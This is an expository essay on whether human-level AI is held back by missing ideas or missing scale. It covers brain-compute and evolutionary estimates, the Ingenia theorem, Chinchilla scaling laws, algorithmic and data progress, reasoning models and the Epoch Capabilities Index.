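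Carlsmith gave less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ operations a second. Physics gives a rough upper limit of about that size. Erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. The argument assumes that each operation erases at least one bit, and Carlsmith did not consider it conclusive.

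| Computer or estimate | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| PDP-10, the Stanford mainframe of the 1970s | 10⁶ |
| Human brain, according to Moravec | 10¹⁴ |
| Human brain, according to Carlsmith | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Nvidia V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 | 10¹⁴ |
| Nvidia H100, a data-center chip released in 2022 | 10¹⁵ |
| Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer of 2020 that cost about $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

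One chip now does as many operations a second as Carlsmith thought would probably be enough. But his figures assume that the right software already exists, and that the computer has enough memory and can move data around quickly. A learning system gets its software through training, which takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith's example was an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and a billion times as many to train.

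His colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation training might take in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the brain performs 10²⁴ operations in that time. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion pieces of text takes six times as many. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020, and the compute available for the largest training runs has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026, about 200 times what the brain performs in those 32 years.

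Hardware therefore passed these estimates before anyone reached human-level intelligence. The estimates may be too low, and Carlsmith left a small chance that his central figure was too low by a factor of a million. If they are about right, hardware is already fast enough for machines to do everything people do, and the remaining difficulty is producing the software. The obstacle could still be a lack of scale, since training may need much more compute and data than a child needs to learn. Brains may also learn by some method nobody has found.

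The timing does support Moravec's view, though. He predicted in 1998 that $1,000 computers would match the brain in the 2020s, and AI's abilities broadened greatly in that decade. If AI had lacked only ideas, there would be no reason for the breakthroughs to come just as hardware reached this level. However, the AI systems behind these breakthroughs run in data centers, not on $1,000 machines.

Cotra did not believe that 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a machine. One reason was that existing systems had needed far more than a human lifetime of experience. GPT-3 had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had practiced for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Another reason was that babies may be born with a good deal of knowledge, such as a sense of what faces look like or how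 objects move. If evolution supplied part of what people know, an estimate that counts only computation after birth leaves out most of the computation required.

### Moravec's paradox and the evolutionary argument

Evolution also helps explain which tasks are hard for machines. Early AI programs did fairly well at logic and algebra, which people study for years, and very badly at seeing and walking, which toddlers can do. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made them extremely good at both. Arithmetic and formal reasoning are recent inventions, and the brain has no special machinery for them. He estimated that a person doing a sum by hand uses tens of billions of neurons to handle about one digit a second. If those neurons were rewired as arithmetic circuits,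 the person would calculate a million times faster than an early computer. Computers had seemed impressive because people compared them with humans at a task humans do very inefficiently.

In 1998 Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and advancing computer performance to water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and memorization were lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were foothills. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the highest peaks, and he expected the water to cover them within another half century.

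The predicted order has held up well for mathematics and housework, but less well for recognizing objects in photographs. Vision is one of the oldest animal skills, yet neural networks became good at labeling pictures long before any system could prove famous theorems. They had millions of labeled photographs to learn from, whereas robots have very little recorded data about how hard to squeeze a tomato. A shortage of data and a long evolutionary history both predict that robots will lag, so the lag alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because people can collect missing data much faster than evolution refined the human hand.

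Moravec and Chalmers used evolution to argue that human-level AI is achievable. Evolution produced human intelligence by keeping whatever variations worked, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains that this argument can be interpreted in two ways. It can mean that the problem is easy enough for clever people to solve in their own way, or that a fast enough computer could repeat evolution's search. For the second interpretation, one can try to estimate how much computing the search would take.

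Cotra calculated it as follows. The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Through most of that time, the typical ancestor was probably tiny, so she used modern roundworms as a stand-in. She assumed 10²¹ animals alive at once, each performing 10,000 operations a second, which makes 10²⁵ operations a second in all. Over the whole period this comes to

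10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ operations a second = 10⁴¹ operations.

She treated this as a high estimate of what it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She also made several lower estimates, some of which depend on the "horizon", or how long a system has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

| Starting point for Cotra's estimate | Median number of operations for training |
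|---|---|
| One human upbringing, multiplied by 1,000 because machines learn less efficiently | 10²⁷ |
| A brain-sized neural network, with a horizon of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ |
| A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| A brain-sized network, with a horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| A brain-sized network, with a horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ |
| All the nervous systems in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ |

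These medians differ by a factor of a hundred trillion, which suggests how little anyone knew. Still, Cotra was about 90 percent confident that 10⁴¹ operations or fewer would be enough with the methods of 2020. Evolution was under no pressure to save computation. Its populations were far larger than a search for intelligence needs, and animals often died for reasons unrelated to how clever they were. AlphaStar's training had used about as much computation as all those ancestral nervous systems performed in a fraction of a second, so if engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish.

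Her calculation counts only the work done inside nervous systems. Evolution also tested every animal in a physical world, and a computer would have to simulate one. Shulman and Bostrom thought a much simpler world would probably do, but nobody has shown what it would have to contain. Their own estimate, which counted neurons instead of operations, was that repeating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ in total. They doubted that even a century of steady improvement in chips would be enough unless engineers found ways to greatly reduce the computation needed. They saw no way to tell whether that reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten.

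Effective compute, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms, has grown faster than Cotra forecast. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the forecast implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but the actual rate was about 10.7-fold, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third every year. If this pace held through 2026, the largest training runs would now be worth about 10²⁹ operations in 2020 terms. That is well above the estimate based on a human upbringing, and below the lowest estimate for a brain-sized network by a factor of less than 100. Going from 10²³ to 10⁴¹ would take about 32 years at the slower rate and 17 or 18 at the faster one, if spending and chip production could keep up. Better algorithms accounted for nearly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, so what is usually called scaling has depended heavily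 on many small ideas.

### Whether evolution was lucky

The evolutionary argument assumes that intelligence did not evolve by a fluke. Shulman and Bostrom's main point is that our existence is poor evidence for this. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, everyone who wondered about it would live on one of those planets. In that case, repeating Earth's history on a computer would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence.

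Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favor theories on which more observers like themselves exist. This favors the view that intelligence evolves easily so strongly that almost no biological evidence could outweigh it, which makes some philosophers distrust the assumption. Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers. Since every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, people can't infer how likely that was from the fact that it happened on Earth, and they have to look for other evidence.

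Abilities that evolved more than once are evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses developed good memories and tool use independently of humans. Crows did so separately, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Observers must find intelligence among their own ancestors, but this selection effect does not explain why octopuses are also clever. Evolving fairly clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck.

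The timing of human evolution is further evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve. Suppose intelligence required n hard steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then proportional to tⁿ. Among planets where all the steps happen, the share that finish in the first 80 percent of the habitable period is 0.8ⁿ. Humans appeared about 80 percent of the way through Earth's habitable period, with roughly one billion of its 5.5 billion years left. With seven hard steps, 21 percent of the planets that complete them would do so as early as Earth did, and with twenty, only about 1 percent would. There were probably few such steps, and it is very unlikely that more than one came in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

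This evidence has a large gap because it doesn't show how likely nervous systems were to evolve. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and as far as Shulman and Bostrom could tell, nervous systems had evolved only once. Their origin may therefore have been the step that took extraordinary luck, if any step did. Engineers already have artificial neurons that learn, though these may lack some important property of real ones.

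If evolution was not extremely lucky, a blind search of 10⁴¹ operations is enough to produce human-level intelligence, and no deep principle is needed. But that is so much computation that in practice researchers need to find shortcuts. The argument is a reason to think human-level AI is possible, but it is little help in predicting how soon people will find a way to build it with a feasible amount of computation.

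### A proof that learning to act like a person is intractable

Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no realistic computer could handle large cases. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues announced a proof that making human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They call the result the Ingenia theorem. It concerns a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them.

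Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves suitably a little more often than random guessing would. In symbols, the program must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and Bₛ is the set of behaviors that would be human-like in that situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a randomly chosen behavior would be human-like. The margin ε may shrink as n, the length of the situation's description, grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If one behavior in ten is human-like, for example, the program has to be right slightly more than 10 percent of the time. A human-level machine would have to do far better than that, so a proof that even this low standard is intractable would be a very strong result.

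The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable under standard assumptions. The solver is given examples, each a string of zeros and ones labeled 0 or 1, and must decide whether a short program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin flip. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task, she could run it on these examples and determine which case holds by checking whether the resulting program beats a coin flip on new ones. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so it cannot exist under those assumptions.

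*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the argument's weak point. The argument depends on having a method that can learn from any set of examples a computer can generate efficiently, but Dr. Ingenia needs only a method that works on human behavior. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey grammar. A method could exploit regularities like these and still fail completely on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

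He showed that the same reasoning would also "prove" that computers cannot efficiently learn tasks they have already learned. The mathematics would stay the same if human behavior were replaced with the labels of ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The reasoning would apply equally to telling bright pictures from dark ones. The theorem establishes only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

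Repairing the proof would require describing human behavior mathematically and then proving that this behavior in particular is hard to learn. Pointing to procedures designed to be unpredictable, such as encrypting a message with a secret key, would not be enough. People sometimes carry them out, and no learner could predict the result without the key, but that is hardly what anyone means by human-like intelligence. A proof would also have to deal with the assumptions built into each learning method. Some networks learn photographs easily because they are designed on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture. Repairing the proof would therefore also mean showing that no design suits human behavior equally well.

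Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, though he did not claim to have shown that human-like AI is easy to learn. He also thought this style of proof faced fundamental barriers. LLMs also predict what people will write far better than chance in an enormous range of situations. This does not strictly contradict the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows as problems get larger without limit. But for the same reason, even a valid theorem of this kind would not show whether the situations people actually face are large enough for that difficulty to matter.

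### Worms, flies and missing principles

The worm *C. elegans*, which Brooks used as an example in 2018, suggests a difficulty that faster computers would not remove. If Cotra's estimate of 10,000 operations a second for its nervous system is about right, the computers AI researchers used in 1960 were already a hundred times faster. Biologists have had a nearly complete map of the connections among its 302 neurons since 1986. Yet researchers have failed to simulate the worm, which fits Brooks's older suspicion that models of living things lack something fundamental.

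A simpler possibility is that biologists lacked measurements. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another, and often not whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. The diagram also omits the chemicals that neurons release to influence distant neurons. In 2023 Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one by one and recorded how the rest responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of these chemicals.

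The simulations have improved with better data. In December 2024 a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published a virtual worm with detailed models of 136 neurons, a flexible body and a fluid to move through. It zigzagged toward food much as real worms do. The team had to adjust the strengths of the connections between neurons until the model's activity matched recordings from living worms, and the model reproduces only a small part of the animal's behavior.

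Work on fruit flies has moved faster. In October 2024, a large collaboration called FlyWire published the wiring of an entire adult fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model by having every neuron follow the same simple rule of adding up its inputs and firing when the total passes a threshold. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts to feed also became active. Experiments with real flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested. However, the model had no body, and its neurons stayed silent until something stimulated them.

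Neither the virtual worm nor the model fly comes close to reproducing everything the animal does, so Brooks's example is still somewhat persuasive. But their partial success came from adding measurements to ordinary models of neurons, not from a new principle. If these simulations do lack a principle, it is more likely to concern learning than reflexes, since neither model learns from experience.

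## Experiments on scale: what more computing and data have bought

Estimates of how much computing power human-level intelligence needs differ by many orders of magnitude. Companies have spent years gathering more direct evidence by adding computing power and data to existing methods. Two short essays from March 2019, written before most of this scaling, present opposite views of what it would achieve.

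### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Rich Sutton, who helped found modern reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of AI research the winning methods had been general ones that could use more and more computing power. He thought researchers kept missing this because computing power seems roughly fixed over the few years a project lasts, so the obvious way to do better is to build in what people know about the task. Over a longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and a simpler method overtakes one built on that knowledge.

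Chess and Go were his plainest examples. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use what strong players understand about the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by searching far more deeply. Go programmers spent another twenty years trying to avoid search, but none of that work mattered once programs searched on a large scale and learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. The same thing happened in speech recognition. In a 1970s competition sponsored by the US military's research agency, entrants that relied on statistics and much more computation beat those that built in facts about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later did better still with even less built-in knowledge.

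Sutton was not saying that ideas are useless. Search and learning are both ideas, and he wanted researchers to look for more methods of that kind instead of giving machines their own conclusions about space, objects or other minds. (He later came to doubt that LLMs were a good example of his lesson.)

Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, replied six days later that AI still needed human ingenuity, only in a different place. Deep learning's best-known success, image labeling, used convolutional networks, which people had designed to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the frame. These networks still could not work out an object's true color under changing light. Brooks argued that collecting and labeling enough pictures to teach them this would build in human knowledge just as surely as programming it directly. He also objected to the resources that networks required. They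 needed huge numbers of examples where a person needs a handful, only very large companies could afford to train many of them, and improvements in chips were slowing. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain.

Brooks was wrong about some of this. He expected each new problem to need its own network design and eventually its own chips, but the transformer now handles text, images and sound, mostly on the same kinds of chip. He also thought a network would need an absurd amount of computing to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Transformers have much less of that knowledge built in than convolutional networks, but they are now common in vision. Chips did improve more slowly, but companies made up for it by buying far more of them.

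Brooks was right about data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had over $1 billion in revenue. Much of this money pays for human judgment about what a model should learn. Brooks was also right that people need far fewer examples than AI systems do, and that training the best systems would become too expensive for universities.

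One reader of his essay thought that both men were right, and that the best systems would always combine built-in knowledge with brute force. This fairly describes what followed, although people have put less knowledge into the network's design than Brooks expected and more into its training data.

### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as its developers add parameters, data and compute. A company could therefore estimate how well a very large model would predict text before paying to train it. Kaplan's group recommended using most of any extra compute to train larger models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, this was a mistake, because the group had extrapolated from the early part of training, before each model had finished learning.

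Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model reads. The loss L measures error. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. The other letters are constants, which Hoffmann's group estimated as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. No model can get below E, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little data.

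The group then trained a model of its own, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Because compute is proportional to N × D, training the second model takes a hundred times as much compute. The typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 14 percent to 16 percent. This small increase removes half of the error that any model could remove.

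A small fall in average loss can also come with a large gain in ability. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the small improvements on each token multiply, so the larger model gives the true passage a probability about 200,000 times as high. Small gains in accuracy compound similarly over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete a twenty-step task without a mistake 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent a step, it will succeed 82 percent of the time.

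Rare tokens matter as well. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1 percent to 90 percent. It has more or less learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.0045.

DeepMind's models show the effect. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about as much compute as Chinchilla. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only about 0.05 above Chinchilla's. But on a test of 57 school and professional subjects, Gopher got 60 percent of the questions right and Chinchilla got 67.5 percent.

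For the same reasons, nobody can use the formula to predict which abilities a larger model will have. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so two models with the same loss could be good at different things. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and on a few tasks larger models have done worse. The formula could keep predicting loss accurately even if models never gained some ability that people have. Its success is good evidence that scale improves text prediction, but we can't tell from it whether AI research is missing an idea.

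The formula is also less exact than its decimal places suggest. The training runs behind it stop at about 16 billion parameters, as the data reused in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) show, so both of the calculations above extrapolate. A second problem concerns how to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and data. The loss is lowest when

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that if a and b are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with model size. Hoffmann's group put that ratio at about 20, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher had used only one or two tokens per parameter. But with the published constants and Chinchilla's compute, the formula's optimum is about 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, a ratio above 90. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found the same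 kind of conflict between the fitted formula and the group's two other methods. The choice between the two ratios makes little difference to the result, since the formula gives a loss of 1.93 at one and 1.94 at the other.

Companies no longer aim for the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. It gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model for millions of users. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that such models keep improving far past the usual ratio, though more slowly than the formula predicts.

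### Dividing progress between ideas and scale

Several groups have tried to measure how much of the improvement in language models came from better methods and how much from more compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same collections of text. They started from Hoffmann's formula, assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token more effective by a constant factor every year, and looked for the factor that best fitted the data.

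Researchers found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Between 2014 and 2023, better methods improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. The actual compute used in the largest training runs grew about a millionfold over the same period, accounting for 58 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

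Ho and colleagues also used the Shapley value, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By that measure, scale accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement. They warned that new methods and larger models had usually arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. They also could not distinguish better methods from better data. They had never observed a gain of 22,000 directly, because nobody had trained a 2014 design with that much compute.

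Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by experiment. They trained small transformers of up to 29 million parameters, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to less than 100 times, far below 22,000.

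They found that this was because the best improvements help more at larger scale. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older type of language network, at a high level of error, and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. If, for illustration, the compute an LSTM needs were proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.25, each 10,000-fold increase in the transformer's compute would make its advantage ten times as large.

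Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the compute of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to transformers supplied a factor of 352, Hoffmann's better balance of parameters and data another 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The estimate's weakness is its long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the curves extend to about 100,000 times the compute used in the experiments, and calls the extrapolation heroic.

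If the result is even roughly right, it weakens the case for treating missing ideas and missing scale as rival explanations. The transformer was a new idea, but someone with a small computer would have gained little from it. McCarthy expected that much smaller machines would be enough once people had the right idea, but this has not been true of the transformer, the most important idea of the past decade.

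The result also means that no single number can describe how fast methods improve. Gundlach's group gave the example of a "mixture of experts," a transformer that uses only part of its network for each token. It needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at every size, so its advantage over ordinary transformers does not grow. But the same series of models seems to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the models keep getting larger.

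*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they knew large computers were coming. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have looked for methods that suit small computers, and perhaps found them.

Better data may matter more than either the network or its training method. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes.

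The early data consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The latest data came from much larger web crawls, from which a trained program selected the most useful text. This supports Brooks, since selecting good text takes a lot of ingenuity. But Patel and Han tested their models on fairly easy multiple-choice questions in English, and small models benefit most from careful selection because they have less capacity for other text. They also suspected that model research had mainly made very large training runs possible by keeping them from breaking down, which an experiment with small models cannot measure.

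### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

These studies are nearly all about pre-training. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of what people now call reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reinforcement learning has taught them to break problems into steps, check their work and try again. Developers can therefore also add compute by giving the model more reinforcement learning or by letting it reason for longer on each question.

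In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training the network behind its V3 model by rewarding it for solving problems whose answers a program could check. The network's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of how to reason, and its answers grew much longer during the training.

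Reinforcement learning is an old idea, but it began to work for language models only then. Millidge thinks this is mainly because pre-trained models had become good enough. Reward can only teach a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves one problem in a million, nearly all its practice is wasted, but if it solves one in ten, it gets useful feedback often. Scaling up pre-training had brought models to that point, so reinforcement learning, like backpropagation, became effective only with enough scale.

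Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models improved performance as much as using ten times more pre-training compute would have. But these models use more computing for every answer. Accuracy on many tests also rises only with the logarithm of how much text the model writes, so steady gains require exponentially more text. For example, if each tenfold increase in length adds ten percentage points, going from 40 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times as much text.

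So far companies have offset much of this cost. According to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 at about 15 percent of the cost per task, less than eleven weeks after Astra came out. Part of the difference may reflect OpenAI's pricing, so it does not show that compute fell by the same proportion.

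Outsiders know much less about this kind of scaling than about pre-training, because companies publish too little about how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI could not work out a trend. It noted that models had recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

### The trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Any one test soon becomes too easy for the best models, which makes it hard to follow progress over several years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with this by combining many tests into one scale. The method estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness k for each test, so that the model's predicted score on the test is

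1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D))).

Models given different tests can then be scored on the same scale, as long as enough of the tests overlap. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
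| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The last two scores come from Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026. From GPT-4 until early 2025, the best models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year. Using data up to the summer of 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best reasoning models have improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At 6 points a year, no model would have reached 174 until about 2031.

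DeepSeek's models help show how much of the change came from reasoning. V3, released in December 2024, scores 133. R1, built from the same base network and released less than four weeks later, scores 140. That seven-point difference is about as much as the best models had been gaining in a year.

Reasoning may not fully explain the acceleration, though. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, estimated that it began in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Such dates are approximate, but something else may have started to improve models a little earlier.

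Claude Fable 5.2 was also well ahead of the newer, faster trend. Extending that trend to mid-November gives a score of 168, with a 90 percent range of roughly 164 to 174. Some of the gap may arise because Epoch AI recalculates scores as it adds results. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 a few weeks later in Mantell and Stewart (2026), *The Epoch Brief*.

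From GPT-3 to the largest training runs of 2026, compute grew more than a thousandfold, and models improved across nearly everything the index covers. In principle, this growth should separate the two explanations, but every company also changed its methods as it added compute, so the improvement cannot be attributed to scale alone.

The index also doesn't mark a human level, and it doesn't cover housework or learning on the job. Even for office work, a high score can mislead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that the index's two top-scoring models did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. Researchers have also designed tests, such as the ARC series, to look for abilities that an average like this could hide.

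### Data, power and money

People have announced the end of scaling before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes the headlines of late 2024, when companies were reportedly getting too little from larger pre-training runs. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, disappointed many people and seemed to confirm this. But it scores 138 on Epoch AI's index, about 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning. It looked poor because o1, a reasoning model, had reached 143 two months earlier. Pre-training still worked, but it was no longer the best use of additional spending.

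A shortage of text is a more serious limit. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. Nobody knows whether Hoffmann's formula holds at that size, but if it does, even a model with unlimited parameters could not get its loss below 1.73 with that much data. This is close to the formula's floor of 1.69, so the shortage would raise the average loss only slightly. The model could still lack valuable abilities, since rare skills barely affect the average.

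Developers also train models on text written by other models. Patel and Han did not test how well this works, but they expect pre-training to stall if the gains are limited. Reinforcement learning has made the data shortage less urgent in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and a program can check them.

Most jobs have no such checker and few detailed records of how people do them. If AI needed millions of recorded examples of every job, collecting them could take decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers this and other data shortages, and predicts that they would slow rapid progress but not prevent it. So far, developers have been able to get around a shortage of data where answers are easy to check, which is much weaker evidence about work such as nursing or management.

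Brooks worried in 2019 about how much electricity AI would use, and local opposition to data centers has since become a problem too. American voters approved about 38 of 44 proposed limits on data centers in early November 2026 (Linford, 2026, *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout*). Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect 45 percent of planned US capacity. Technology companies in the Nasdaq 100 index then lost about $1.8 trillion in value (Linford, 2026, *Nasdaq selloff signals a costlier, slower AI buildout*).

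Investors were still interested, however. Two weeks later Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public, and the price closed 17 percent above the offer on the first day of trading, according to Linford's *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny* (2026). A lack of money has not yet stopped the growth of compute, and the votes are too recent to have affected it much.

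If chips, electricity or money run short, better methods may not make up for it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that progress in methods could slow as well, because the most valuable improvements need large amounts of compute and may look unimpressive in small experiments. Researchers could then miss an important idea because they lack the compute to test it at the size where it works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an alternative account, in which a shortage would push researchers toward methods that get more out of small computers. Nobody has been able to check which account is right, because compute has grown throughout the period they both describe.

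## Tests built to find abilities that scale does not supply

If AI research is missing an idea, machines should keep failing at something no matter how much compute they get. Five prominent researchers have named the ability they think is missing.

| Researcher | Ability that AI lacks | Date of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests | Learning new skills from little experience | 2019, repeated in 2025 |
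| Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks | Predicting how the physical world will respond to an action | 2022 |
| Rich Sutton | Learning from the results of its own actions | September 2025 |
| Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI | Generalizing from examples as well as people do | November 2025 |
| Rodney Brooks | An ongoing existence, in which no day repeats another | 2018, maintained in January 2026 |

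LeCun likes to compare AI with a cat, which finds its way around, remembers things and plans several moves ahead. The newsletter *AGI Forecasting* summarizes his view as the claim that a transformer trained on text has no model of the physical world, and that making it larger won't give it one. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world. Mitchell told Riley in March 2026 that she agreed such models are needed. She also thought that people are less general than they seem, because much of their range comes from living among other people.

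Sutton told Patel that LLMs learn what a person would say, but not what will happen. Ordinary text prediction gives a model no feedback on whether its own actions worked. Reinforcement learning provides that feedback, but this learning mostly stops when the company releases the model.

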